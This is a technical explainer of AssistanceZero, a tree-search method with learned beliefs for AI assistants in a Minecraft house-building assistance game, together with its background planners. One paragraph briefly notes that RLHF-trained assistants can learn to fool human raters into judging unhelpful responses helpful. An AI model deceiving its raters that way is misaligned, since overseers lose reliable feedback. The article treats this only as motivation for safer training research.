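# AssistanceZero: tree search over beliefs about a human's goal in the Minecraft building game

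## The building game and the planning problem it sets

AssistanceZero is an algorithm for training an AI assistant to help a person finish a task when only the person knows what the finished product should look like. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), all at the University of California, Berkeley, presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning along with a test environment, the Minecraft Building Assistance Game (MBAG). Minecraft is a video game in which players place and break cubic blocks in a three-dimensional world. In MBAG, a person builds a house from a blueprint, and an assistant that can't see the blueprint tries to help. The algorithm combines a neural network that predicts the house and the person's next action with tree search, which plans by simulating many possible sequences of actions before choosing one.

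In a clip on the project's website, a player sees the house as a transparent blueprint laid over the world and marks out the edge of its foundation. The assistant then starts breaking the blocks inside the outline, and the two finish the foundation together. The player types no instruction, and MBAG has no action for sending one. The assistant can infer what to do from the outline because a foundation normally fills the space inside its edge.

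### The assistance game

The formal model is the assistance game, a two-player game in which a human and an assistant share one reward but only the human knows the goal that determines it. Laidlaw and colleagues credit the idea to Fern and colleagues (2014), who called it a hidden-goal Markov decision process, and to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), who called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

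The game has a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions for the human, $\mathcal{A}^H$, another for the assistant, $\mathcal{A}^R$ (the R is for "robot"), a set $\Theta$ of possible goals, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The starting state and goal $\theta$ come from a fixed distribution $p(s_1, \theta)$. At every timestep, both players act at once and receive the same reward $R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)$, and the game moves to a new state with probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t)$. The goal stays fixed for the whole episode and affects the reward but not how blocks behave.

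The players differ in what they can base their actions on. The human's policy $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$ depends on the current state and the goal. The assistant's policy $\pi_R(a^R \mid h)$ depends on the history $h$, which holds every past state, both players' past actions and the current state. Rewards are absent from the history, and they have to be: an assistant that could read the reward after each block would find out about the goal by trial and error, with no need to pay attention to the human. For a given pair of policies the joint return is

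$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right],$$

the expected sum of shared rewards, with later rewards counting for less.

Assuming that the human policy ignores the past is a simplification. Laidlaw and colleagues base it on a result from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that some optimal human policy has this form. The result applies only to optimal humans, and the people who later played the game need not have been optimal.

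Laidlaw and colleagues present this set-up as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training chatbots to give responses that human raters prefer. A rater can mistake an unhelpful response for a helpful one, and training then reinforces whatever caused the mistake. In an assistance game the reward depends on the human's actual goal, so fooling the human does not increase it. The argument holds only if the goal is recorded during training, which is easy for a grid of blocks but much harder for most things people want help with.

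### What a fixed human does to the problem

Solving the entire game would mean choosing the human's and the assistant's policies together. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a recent restatement of the theory, describes this aim as finding a team strategy with the highest expected return. A designer of assistants cannot choose how people behave, so Laidlaw and colleagues fix one human policy and look for a best response to it, meaning an assistant policy that earns the most shared reward with that human.

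Once the human policy is fixed, there is only one decision-maker left. Laidlaw and colleagues take this point from Shah and colleagues (2020), who showed that finding a best response is equivalent to solving a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A POMDP is a decision problem for a single agent that cannot see part of the state. Here the full state is the pair $(s, \theta)$, of which the assistant sees $s$. The human becomes one more source of chance in the environment. If the assistant takes action $a^R$, the probability of reaching $s'$ is

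$$P(s' \mid s, a^R, \theta) = \sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\, p(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R),$$

and averaging over the human's actions in the same way gives the expected reward. The assistant then observes the new state and the action the human took. *NOPA* (2023), which applies the same split to household help, uses the more specific name "mixed-observability" process, because the physical world is in plain view and only the goal is missing.

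An agent in a POMDP has to act on a belief, a probability distribution over what it cannot see. In an assistance game that is a distribution over goals given the history. Write $b_t(\theta)$ for the belief before the human acts at time $t$. Bayes' rule gives

$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto b_t(\theta)\, \pi_H(a^H_t \mid s_t, \theta).$$

The assistant updates its belief about $\theta$ only from the human's choices, including the choice to stand still. The assistant chose its own action without knowing $\theta$, so that action gives no evidence about it, and the physics of the blocks is the same for every house.

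The update also depends on how the assistant assumes the human behaves. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* uses a small building task as its running example, where the human wants one of two Tetris shapes and the next block can usually go either to the side or on top. Suppose, for illustration, that people who want shape A place the block to the side 80% of the time, and people who want shape B do so 30% of the time. One block to the side then moves an even belief to 0.8/1.1, or about 73%, in favour of A. If the figure for A were 40%, the same block would move the belief only to 57%. A best response is therefore best for the human policy it assumes, and an assistant with a poor model of people can draw wrong conclusions even from clear behaviour. This makes the construction of the simulated human a large part of Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

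Some assistance games make the inference trivial. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies a game in which the human either does nothing or reveals the complete reward function in a single turn. The assistant must choose good actions before that turn, and afterwards it faces an ordinary planning problem with a known goal. In MBAG, the assistant learns about the goal gradually, block by block, as building proceeds, and must decide at each step whether it has seen enough to act.

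That decision makes the planning hard. An early action may be wrong, but a later one is worth less because of the discount, or nothing if the human has already done the job. A good policy also has to account for what the assistant will learn later, since the human's next three blocks may make an uncertain wall obvious. Laidlaw and colleagues cite complexity results going back to 1987 for the view that planning under this kind of uncertainty is intractable in general. Earlier work on assistance games mostly used about ten goals or fewer, on small two-dimensional grids with tasks such as collecting lemons or gemstones.

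### The rules of MBAG

The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, 1,100 in all. Each location holds one of ten block types, including air. The state consists of the blocks, the positions of the two players and their inventories. A player can occupy any free location in the grid.

At each step a player can do nothing, move one location in any of six directions, place a block of a chosen type at a chosen location, or break the block at a chosen location. Players can only place or break blocks within a limited distance, so walking or flying into range takes much of their time. An episode ends when the house is complete or after 1,500 steps.

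Laidlaw and colleagues put the number of possible actions at "over 20,000", and it takes a little work to see where that comes from. Breaking gives one action per location and placing gives ten, one for each block type. With the no-op and the six moves, the total is 1,100 × 11 + 7 = 12,107. The paper's figure needs a further kind of action, giving a block to the other player, which again comes in ten types per location:

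$$1{,}100 \times (1 + 10 + 10) + 7 = 1{,}100 \times 21 + 7 = 23{,}107.$$

Players can give each other blocks only in a different version of MBAG, where they gather materials from a regenerating palette at one side of the world. The experiments use the version with unlimited blocks. The network still has outputs for giving, but the game the assistants played has closer to 12,000 actions than 23,000, or slightly fewer without "placing" air. Most of these are invalid at any given moment because the location is out of reach or there is nothing there to break. The smaller number of actions makes planning little easier in practice, since even a few hundred valid actions per step over 1,500 steps produce far too many sequences to enumerate.

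Laidlaw and colleagues made blocks unlimited to make the assistant's job harder. If materials were scarce, the assistant could help by fetching them without knowing what the house should look like. With unlimited blocks, it has to help with the building itself. They also wanted the building tasks to vary widely in how much knowledge of the plan they require. Digging out a foundation requires very little, while adding the last decorations depends on details the assistant can hardly guess.

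Minecraft itself is slow, so MBAG is a separate simulator, written in Python and C, that runs about 100 times as fast. It can also connect to a real Minecraft session through Malmo, a research add-on from Microsoft. Human players used this connection to build alongside the trained assistants.

### The reward

The goal $\theta$ is a complete target grid that specifies a block type for every location. MBAG measures progress by the edit distance $d(s, \theta)$, the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current grid into the target. The reward for a step is the amount by which the two players' actions reduced that distance:

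$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta) = d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta),$$

where $s'$ is the state after both actions. A correct place or break earns +1 and an incorrect one earns −1. The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would punish every correct block. Its text describes the reward as given here, so the printed formula is evidently a slip.

Without discounting, the rewards over an episode add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so repeatedly placing and breaking the same block gains nothing. The total also doesn't depend on who did the work, and there is no penalty for the human's effort. If the human would have finished the house alone, an assistant can raise the return only by getting correct blocks in place sooner, which the discount factor rewards. Any work the assistant saves the human in MBAG is a by-product of this speed. Laidlaw and colleagues trained with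 $\gamma = 0.95$, so a correct block 20 steps from now is worth about 0.36 of a correct block now, and one 50 steps away about 0.08.

The reward also implies a rough rule for when a guess is worth making. Suppose the assistant gives probability $q$ to a particular block type at an empty location. If that type is right, placing it earns +1. If the location should stay empty, the reward is −1 because somebody will have to remove the block. If another type belongs there, somebody must break the wrong block before placing the right one, so the distance goes from one to two and the reward is again −1. The expected immediate reward is therefore $2q - 1$, which is positive only when $q$ is above one half. Similarly, breaking an existing block has a positive expected reward when the probability that it belongs there is below one half. This calculation covers only one step and ignores what the human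 might do next, but it explains why an assistant that is mostly unsure should mostly avoid placing or breaking blocks.

In an appendix on training, Laidlaw and colleagues write that placing the wrong type of block in a location that needs one earns 0, whereas the edit distance gives −1. This difference can change whether an assistant should guess. Suppose it is certain that a wall passes through some location but considers three materials equally likely. Under the edit distance, a guess has an expected reward of −1/3, so the assistant should hold back. Under the appendix's rule, the expected reward is +1/3, so it should go ahead. The instructions for *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*, the code package that accompanies the paper, refer to a folder of recorded human play whose name includes "place_wrong_reward_-1". That favours the edit-distance reading, although one dataset's folder name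 is weak evidence about how every assistant was trained.

### Where the houses come from

The goals are houses designed by people. For *CraftAssist*, a Facebook AI Research project on Minecraft assistants that follow typed commands, Gray, Srinet and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers to build a house in 30 minutes with no further guidance, and released the 2,586 results. *Order-Aware Generative Modeling Using the 3D-Craft Dataset* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2019) describes what appears to be the same collection after cleaning. It reports around 200 builders and an average of 635 blocks and 10.9 block types per house, with blocks filling about a quarter of the box that encloses each house.

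Most houses in the dataset are too big for MBAG, which requires a one-block gap on every side of the house. This leaves room for 9 × 8 × 8 locations, or 576 in total, fewer than the number of blocks in the average original house. Laidlaw and colleagues scale a house down if it is no more than twice the permitted size, and presumably drop the rest. Some variety in materials is probably lost too, because MBAG has only nine block types besides air. They use separate sets of houses for training and testing. Neither the paper nor the code's instructions give the number of houses left after the size limit or the number in each set, but the dataset supplies at most 2,586.

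This seems at odds with the paper's abstract, which cites "over $10^{400}$ possible goals". That figure counts the arrangements of blocks that could in principle be a goal. If each location can hold one of ten block types, filling 400 locations gives $10^{400}$ combinations, and filling all 576 gives $10^{576}$. Almost all of these arrangements would be random blocks that nobody would call a house. Laidlaw and colleagues do not explain how they reached their exponent, and the algorithm does not use it.

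The assistant has to help build houses it did not see in training, so its belief has to cover an enormous space of possible block arrangements. If it only had to help with training houses, the belief would be a list of at most 2,586 probabilities, and a computer could apply Bayes' rule to every entry after each human action. But that assistant would fail on the first test house, because the true goal would not be on its list. The task is feasible because houses are regular. Walls continue and roofs tend to be symmetrical, so a few blocks from the human can rule out many arrangements. The assistant has to learn these regularities from a couple of thousand examples at most. This is harder than the older games with their short lists of goals, though perhaps not by as much as the four hundred orders of magnitude between the numbers of possible goals would suggest.

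### Three measures of help

The assistant tries to maximise return, but return is hard to interpret, so Laidlaw and colleagues report three other quantities, averaged over many episodes. Goal percentage is how much of the house is complete at the end, whoever built it. Human actions is the number of place and break actions the human took, excluding movement. The assistant's share of the goal is the percentage of the whole house that the assistant built.

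The assistant's share is a net figure, so it is negative when an assistant does more damage than good. One unsuccessful version of a comparison assistant scored −14.4%, and the simulated human completed less of the house with it than alone.

A drop in human actions is a good sign only if the goal percentage does not fall, because a human might also place fewer blocks when the assistant is in the way. The baseline is the same human building alone, and a useful assistant should match or beat that goal percentage with fewer human actions. In the later study with real players, who built each house to completion, Laidlaw and colleagues divided each person's action count by the number of actions that person needed without help. This adjusts for differences between large and small houses and between efficient and wasteful builders.

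## Tree search with hidden information before AssistanceZero

An assistant in MBAG cannot see the goal and has too many possible action sequences to check them all. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) made it practical to search large numbers of sequences in problems where everything is visible, and later planners extended it to problems with hidden states or unknown rules. These planners guess what is hidden, simulate as if the guess were true, and repeat this with many different guesses. In MBAG, each guess would be an entire house, and a planner would quickly run out of good guesses.

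### Search when nothing is hidden

With 200 valid actions at every step, an exhaustive search five steps ahead would have to compare $200^5$, or 320 billion, action sequences. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) samples only some of them. It grows a tree in which each node is a state and each branch is an action. For every action $a$ at a state $s$, it records $N(s,a)$, the number of times it has tried the action there, and $Q(s,a)$, the average return that followed.

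Each simulation has four stages. During selection, the planner starts at the current state and moves down the tree, picking an action at each node by a fixed rule. When it reaches a state that the tree does not yet contain, it adds a node for it, which is the expansion stage. It then evaluates the new state, traditionally with a rollout: it plays on with random actions and adds up the discounted rewards. In the backup stage it returns to the top and updates every action it took on the way down:

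$$N(s,a) \leftarrow N(s,a) + 1, \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \frac{R - Q(s,a)}{N(s,a)},$$

where $R$ is the return from that point onwards. The second update keeps $Q$ equal to the average of all the returns so far. When time runs out, the planner takes the best-looking action in the real world and starts a new search from wherever it ends up.

Much depends on the selection rule. A planner that always picks the highest average can abandon a good action after one unlucky simulation, and a planner that spreads its simulations evenly wastes most of them. Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, treated every node as a multi-armed bandit, the problem of a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts. Their algorithm, UCT, selects the action with the largest value of

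$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}},$$

where $N(s)$ counts all visits to the node and $c$ sets the size of the bonus for rarely tried actions. Suppose a node has had 100 visits. Action A has 80 of them and an average of 0.6, and action B has 20 and an average of 0.5. With $c = \sqrt{2}$, A scores 0.6 + 0.34 = 0.94 and B scores 0.5 + 0.68 = 1.18, so UCT tries B next. If B keeps disappointing, its bonus shrinks and the search goes back to A.

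Unlike a slot machine's odds, the average return from an action near the top of the tree changes as the planner learns to choose better further down. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that if UCT's bonus is large enough, the probability of choosing a wrong action at the root still goes to zero as the number of simulations grows. On random game trees with $B$ moves per turn and $D$ turns, the number of simulations needed to find the correct move grew roughly as $B^{D/2}$, the square root of the number of move sequences. This is far fewer simulations than trying every sequence would take, but the number is still exponential in the depth.

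UCT on its own would do badly in a game like MBAG. An untried action has an infinite bonus, so UCT tries each valid action once before it repeats any. With 200 valid actions and 100 simulations, the search tree would never get deeper than one action. The random rollouts would also estimate the value of each action poorly, because they would mostly put the wrong blocks in the wrong places, and that noise would hide the difference between a good and a bad first action.

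### What AlphaZero added

AlphaZero replaced random rollouts and the equal initial treatment of all moves with a neural network. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained a network that takes a board position and outputs a vector $\mathbf{p}$ of move probabilities and an estimate $v$ of the game's outcome. The probabilities, called the prior, direct the search towards moves that are probably good. The search uses $v$ to evaluate a new node without playing the game out. Selection favours moves with a high prior, a high average value and few visits, so the search can ignore most legal moves and still look many moves ahead.

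The network starts with random weights and learns from games against itself. At each move, AlphaZero runs a search of 800 simulations and turns the visit counts at the root into a probability distribution $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, from which it picks its move. When the game ends with outcome $z$ (−1, 0 or +1), training adjusts the network's weights $w$ to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert w \rVert^2.$$

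The first term trains the value estimate to match the result of the game, the second trains the prior to match the search, and the third keeps the weights small. If the network gave a move a 10% probability and the search spent 60% of its simulations on it, training pushes that probability towards 60%. The next search starts from a better prior and can find even better moves. The search therefore improves the network as well as choosing moves, which matters a good deal for AssistanceZero.

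AlphaZero used this approach in chess and lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, although it examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish examined 70 million. It also needed 44 million training games. Silver and colleagues suggest that tree search and neural networks work well together partly because MCTS averages over many positions, so the network's errors tend to cancel out, while traditional minimax search carries the largest errors up to the root. Errors can only cancel out if they differ from one position to the next. If a planner were wrong about which house the person wanted, the same mistake would affect every simulation and averaging wouldn't remove it.

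AlphaZero also knows the rules perfectly, and uses them to work out the position after each move, tell when a game is over and score it. It can plan for the opponent's moves because it knows the opponent's aim and can use the same network to choose for both sides. In an assistance game, a planner that doesn't know the human's goal can't compute the reward or the next state.

### POMCP: guess the hidden state

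In *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, Silver and Veness (2010) adapted UCT to problems with a hidden state. Their algorithm, POMCP, represents the belief by a collection of particles, each a complete guess at the hidden state. In MBAG, a particle would be one complete house. Using particles lets POMCP avoid exact belief updates. If each node of the tree were an exact belief, the search would have to apply Bayes' rule at every simulated step. In a large problem even one such update can take too long, and a search would need many thousands.

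Each simulation begins by drawing a particle at random and treating it as the true state. The planner then moves down a tree in which each node is a sequence of past actions and observations, called a history, and picks actions with the UCT rule. At each step, a simulator takes the guessed state and the action and returns a new state, an observation and a reward. The observation determines which branch the simulation follows. The planner then adds a new node, runs a rollout and backs up the result as before.

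Since the nodes are histories, the planner cannot tailor an action to the particle it drew. If two candidate houses have led to the same observations so far, their simulations pass through the same node and contribute to the same averages. An action gets a high $Q$ there only if it does well across both houses. When a later observation separates them, the tree branches and the planner can choose a different action on each branch. POMCP can therefore account for the value of waiting for information or looking for it without a special rule.

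After the search, the agent takes the best action and receives a real observation. POMCP keeps only the part of the tree that matches this action and observation. It then filters the particles by rejection, drawing an old particle, simulating the real action from it, and keeping the resulting state only if the simulated observation matches the real one. It repeats this until the collection is full again.

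Silver and Veness proved that the search finds the optimal values in the limit if the belief is correct, and tested the whole algorithm, POMCP, on three problems. In Rocksample, a simulated Mars rover decides which rocks are worth collecting. On a version with 247,808 states, POMCP scored 20.0 with one second of computation per action, while SARSOP, a planner that uses an explicit model of the problem, scored 21.6 after 1,000 seconds of advance computation. On a version with 7.4 million states, too large for the explicit planners, POMCP scored 15.3 and rollouts without a tree scored 7.6. In a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{56}$ states and very limited senses, POMCP averaged 260 points without any expert hints, twice as many as rollouts alone. In Battleship, POMCP sank all the ships in over 50 fewer shots than random play, but the tree added little to rollouts alone.

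POMCP can clearly work with a large number of hidden possibilities, since Pac-Man has $10^{56}$ states. The planner never has to list them, but its simulated observations must match real ones often enough. Battleship and Pac-Man made matches more likely because their observations are small. The agent receives one bit per shot in Battleship, hit or miss, and ten bits per step in Pac-Man.

Even so, Silver and Veness had to add new particles in both games. After each move, they made small changes to existing particles, such as swapping two ships or moving a ghost, and kept the results that fitted the evidence. They call this reinvigoration, and it is meant to counter particle deprivation, the loss of all guesses close to the truth.

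### BAMCP: guess the rules

In a Bayes-adaptive problem, the agent sees the state but does not know the rules for how it changes. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) introduced BAMCP, which adapts POMCP to this case. The agent starts with a prior over possible transition models and updates it from real experience. At the start of each simulation, BAMCP draws one model from the current posterior and uses it throughout the tree and the rollout.

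The planner can leave the belief unchanged during a simulation, even though the simulated agent is supposed to be learning, because the mix of simulations that reach each node reflects the updated belief. In the Tetris illustration from the previous section, the chance of a block to the side was 80% for shape A and 30% for shape B. If the two shapes are equally likely, about 500 of 1,000 simulations will start with each. About 400 of the A simulations and 150 of the B simulations will pass through the node where the block goes to the side. At that node, 400 of 550 simulations, or 73%, are of type A, which matches the probability given by Bayes' rule.

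BAMCP also saves computation through lazy sampling. It draws only the parts of the model that the simulation reaches, each conditioned on the parts already drawn, rather than a full model at the root. For houses, the equivalent would be to sample the block type at a location only when a simulated player acts there. Ten simulated steps by two players involve at most 20 placements or removals, so at most 20 of the 576 locations a house can occupy would need to be sampled.

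Guez and colleagues found that BAMCP did at least as well as seven other methods on standard test problems with up to 1.5 seconds of planning per step. Its lead over the next best method was negligible on the simplest problem (a reward of 387.6 against 386) but large on a maze (965 against 818). They also proved that BAMCP converges to the best possible behaviour given the prior.

An assistance game with a fixed human is close to the problem BAMCP addresses, with the human's behaviour as the unknown part of the transitions. The search could therefore sample a goal house at the root and simulate a person building it. The remaining difference is the reward. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* notes that work on Bayesian reinforcement learning usually places the posterior over transitions only, and BAMCP does the same. In an assistance game the unknown goal also determines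 the reward, so the sampled house would have to be used both to score the simulation and to guide the simulated person. This requires only a small change to the algorithm, but sampling houses from the right posterior is hard.

### From hidden states to hidden goals

Research on assistance avoided that problem by keeping the list of goals short enough to update beliefs about them exactly. The open question was how to choose actions.

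Fern and colleagues used approximations instead of solving their hidden-goal POMDP in full. One is a myopic assistant, which picks the action that is best on average over the possible goals under its current belief, without planning for what it may learn later. Their rollout methods add some lookahead by sampling goals from the belief and simulating the person's pursuit of each.

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, applied a similar average to a robot that helps a user steer it towards an object. The robot chooses

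$$a = \arg\max_a \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, Q_\theta(s, a),$$

where $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is the value of the action if the goal were known to be $\theta$ from then on. A planner can compute each $Q_\theta$ separately, as an ordinary problem with nothing hidden. Users finished tasks faster and with less input than with a standard method that first predicts the goal and then blends the user's command with the robot's. Their ratings were mixed, though, because some disliked giving up control.

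The approximation is optimistic. It accounts for uncertainty when evaluating the current action but assumes that the uncertainty will be gone at the next step, so it places no value on gathering information. Suppose an assistant must fetch either a cup or a bowl, each equally likely to be what a silent person wants. Fetching the right object gives a reward of 10, fetching the wrong one gives −10, and either ends the episode. Waiting gives 0, and asking gives −1 and a truthful answer. The discount factor is 0.95.

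Fetching immediately is worth 0 on average. Hindsight optimization assumes the goal will be clear on the next step, so it values waiting at 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 and asking at 9.5 − 1 = 8.5, and it waits. The person stays silent, so the values never change and it waits forever, earning nothing. A planner that searches over histories asks instead, because its search shows that waiting gives no information about the goal.

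This flaw would do less harm in MBAG, where the assistant can't ask questions and the human reveals the goal by building anyway. An assistant that waits out of false optimism would still learn something by watching the human build. But it could wait too long, and it would never place a block just to find out whether the human removes it.

Macindoe, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2012) addressed the weakness in POMCoP, a computer sidekick for a cooperative pursuit game. They used POMCP, with the human player's intention as the hidden state. The sidekick could therefore evaluate asking a question, or waiting for the player's movements to reveal the intention, using the same averages as for any other action. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2023) used Monte Carlo planning for an assistant that only gives advice and leaves the decision to the person. The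 assistant infers the person's biases as well as the reward, because someone may reject good advice for reasons unrelated to the goal. In the paper's experiments, the advised agents earned more reward than alternatives that automated the task.

### Why sampled houses run out

An assistant for MBAG could therefore run POMCP with houses as particles, but it would lose particles quickly as the human placed blocks. Suppose the planner starts with 10,000 sampled houses and is unsure about the block type at $k$ independent locations, each with $m$ equally likely types. The human then places the correct block at $j$ of them. A sampled house survives only if it has the right type at all $j$, which has probability $m^{-j}$, so the planner can expect $10{,}000/m^j$ survivors.

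| Observed placements ($j$) | 2 possible types | 3 possible types | 10 possible types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 1,111 | 100 |
| 4 | 625 | 123 | 1 |
| 6 | 156 | 14 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 39 | 1.5 | 0.0001 |

The total number of uncertain locations, $k$, doesn't affect how many houses survive, but it does affect how likely each survivor is to be entirely correct. With three types and $k = 20$, about 123 houses are left after four placements, and each has a one in 43 million chance of being right about all 16 remaining locations. The planner doesn't need a perfect house, because 123 survivors still give a usable estimate of the odds at any single location. After eight placements, however, only one or two houses remain, and the planner treats whatever they contain as certain. It would then place blocks that are right only a third of the time.

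POMCP refills its collection of particles after each observation, but when the goal never changes, this only adds copies of existing guesses. In Pac-Man the ghosts move at random, so two copies of a particle soon become different guesses, while two copies of a guessed house stay identical. The ships in Battleship don't move either, and Silver and Veness report that adding new particles was especially important there.

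Several changes could help. Rejection can discard the correct house because a simulated human with that goal may still place a different block first. A planner that knows the human model's probabilities can instead weight each house by how likely the real action would be if that house were the goal, so it doesn't discard a house over the order of construction. It can also allow for mistakes. If people choose the correct block type 95% of the time, a house that disagrees with one placement keeps a little weight. In the three-type example, allowing for mistakes raises the effective number of houses after eight placements from 1.5 to about 3.4, which is still small.

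Reinvigoration is harder for houses than for ships. The simplest edit would copy the human's block into every sampled house. All the houses would then be kept, but the planner's beliefs about the neighbouring blocks, where an assistant can help, would not change. A useful edit would have to change the rest of the wall in a believable way, which requires a model of what houses look like.

The calculation is too pessimistic because it treats block types as independent. If a wall is all oak or all stone, its first block eliminates the houses with the wrong material and the next seven eliminate almost none. Depletion then depends on the number of separate design choices rather than the number of blocks, so a particle filter with a good supply of realistic houses could last much longer than the table suggests. But even if all 2,586 houses in the dataset were available, eight independent three-way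 choices would leave an average of only 0.4 matching houses. AssistanceZero also runs only 100 simulations per decision in training, and a planner with the same budget that drew one house per simulation could draw at most 100 houses.

### Learning the parts that sampling cannot supply

A neural network can replace the particles. Hu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Learned Belief Search* for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. They trained a network to predict a hand from the game's history, using recorded games in which the hidden cards serve as labels. The network generates one card at a time, conditioning each on the cards before it to capture the dependence between them. During search, the planner samples new hands from the network.

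Laidlaw and colleagues describe this approach as closely related to their own way of learning beliefs. A network of this kind does not suffer from depletion, because each sample is new and already takes the whole history into account. But it loses POMCP's convergence guarantee, because the proof assumes a correct belief and the accuracy of a learned belief depends on its training data. For houses, generating one location at a time would also take up to 576 predictions per sample, which is a lot of computation when each decision needs many samples.

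MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learns the rules instead. *MALinZero* (Tang, Chen and Lan, 2025) summarises it as three learned functions. A representation function turns the observations so far into a vector called the latent state. A dynamics function predicts the next latent state and a reward from a latent state and an action. A prediction function produces the prior and the value. The search runs entirely on latent states, so MuZero can plan in a game whose rules nobody has programmed.

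Laidlaw and colleagues object that MuZero assumes full observability and a deterministic next state, and that assistance games have neither. The second assumption seems more serious. MuZero's representation function can take a history of observations, so its latent state could carry some information about a hidden goal, but its dynamics function returns a single next state for each action.

Suppose an assistant thinks oak and stone are equally likely and expects the human to place the first block on the next step. If it waits, it can then place the right material for a reward of +1, or 0.95 after discounting. To find this plan by search, a planner needs two branches after "wait", one where the human places oak and one where the human places stone. With only one branch, the simulated assistant still has to guess after waiting, and a guess between the two materials has an expected reward of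 0. A well-trained value function might still predict the benefit of waiting, but the search would not improve that prediction.

*BetaZero* (Moss and colleagues, 2023) keeps the uncertainty in the tree by making each node a belief. It uses AlphaZero's training loop, with a network that takes a summary of the belief and returns a prior and a value. This solves AlphaZero's problem with hidden states, but BetaZero learns only how to act on a belief. It still computes the belief from a known model of the problem, for example with a particle filter, and in MBAG that filter would deplete as described above.

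Tang and colleagues address the number of actions instead. When $n$ agents have $d$ actions each, a planner that controls all of them faces $d^n$ combinations. MALinZero models the joint return as a sum of one contribution from each agent's action, which leaves $nd$ quantities to estimate. Two players with MBAG's 12,107 actions have about 147 million combinations, so the reduction would be large. In an assistance game, though, the planner chooses only the assistant's action. It has to predict the human's, and it can do this by drawing a single sample.

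The table compares what each planner needs. Earlier planners with a learned prior and value assume either a known way to update the belief or a deterministic world. Learned Belief Search learns the belief but assumes the game's rules are known. AssistanceZero jointly learns the prior, the value, the belief about the goal and a prediction of the human's next action.

| Planner | What it samples | What it learns | What it assumes known |
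|---|---|---|---|
| UCT | Action sequences and their outcomes | Nothing that outlasts the search | The current state and a simulator with rewards |
| AlphaZero | Move sequences | Prior and value | The full position and the rules |
| POMCP | A hidden state for each simulation, from particles | Nothing that outlasts the episode | A starting belief and a simulator of states, observations and rewards |
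| BAMCP | One transition model for each simulation | A posterior over models and a rollout policy | A prior over models, and the rewards |
| Hindsight optimization | Nothing: it averages over a list of goals | Nothing beyond the belief over goals | The list, a model of the user, and the value of each action under each goal |
| POMCoP | The human's intention for each simulation | Nothing beyond the belief over intentions | A set of possible intentions and how people act on each |
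| Learned Belief Search | Hidden cards, from a network | The belief | The rules and the other players' policies |
| BetaZero | Observations and the beliefs that follow | Prior and value for beliefs | A model of the problem and a way to update beliefs |
| MuZero | Action sequences in a learned latent space | Dynamics, rewards, prior and value | That each action has one definite outcome, with nothing important hidden |

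## How the network represents its belief about the goal

At every step, AssistanceZero uses a single neural network to combine the current state of the game with a memory of earlier steps and produce a policy, a value, a belief about the goal and a prediction of the human's next action. The belief consists of 1,100 small probability distributions, one for each location in the grid, rather than a list of candidate houses. These distributions contain much less information than a distribution over whole houses, but they are enough to calculate the expected reward of any single action.

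### From the grid to the outputs

The network's input has the same shape as the world. For each location, the network receives the type of block there now, which player (if any) is standing there, and which player last placed or broke a block there. Each of these is represented by an embedding, a short vector of numbers that training adjusts. The input also includes the players' inventories and the current timestep. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same architecture for their models of the human, but those models receive one more embedding at each location, for the type of block the goal requires. Omitting that embedding is the only thing that hides the goal house from the assistant's network.

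The record of who last changed a location matters because it can distinguish locations that contain the same block. For example, a location can contain air because nobody has touched it or because the human has just removed a block. The removal is good evidence that the old block didn't belong there.

The network's main part, the backbone, has six residual blocks. Each block uses three-dimensional convolutions to compute a new vector for every location from the vectors in the surrounding 5 × 5 × 5 cube, then adds the result to its input. A convolution applies the same weights everywhere, so if the network learns from one house that a row of stone usually continues, it can apply that pattern to walls anywhere in the grid. This helps when there are few houses to learn from.

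Each convolution carries information two locations in each direction, so six residual blocks would carry it 12 locations even if each had only one convolution. The grid is 11 locations long, so a Minecraft block in one corner can affect the prediction in the opposite corner, which the network would need in order to use the symmetry of a roof.

The network's memory comes from two LSTM (long short-term memory) layers in the backbone, which carry a set of numbers from one timestep to the next and learn what to keep and what to overwrite. Laidlaw and colleagues apply them separately at every location, so each location has its own memory of 64 numbers per layer. The formal assistant policy depends on the entire history $h$, but the network receives only the present state and whatever its memory has retained, such as the order in which the human placed the blocks or a wall the human walked past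 without finishing.

The backbone ends with 64 numbers for every location, and four small networks, called heads, turn these into the outputs.

| Head | Raw output | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 11 × 10 × 10 × 28 | A probability for each assistant action |
| Value | One number | The discounted shared reward still to come |
| Goal | 11 × 10 × 10 × 10 | At each location, a probability for each block type |
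| Human action | 11 × 10 × 10 × 28 | A probability for each human action |

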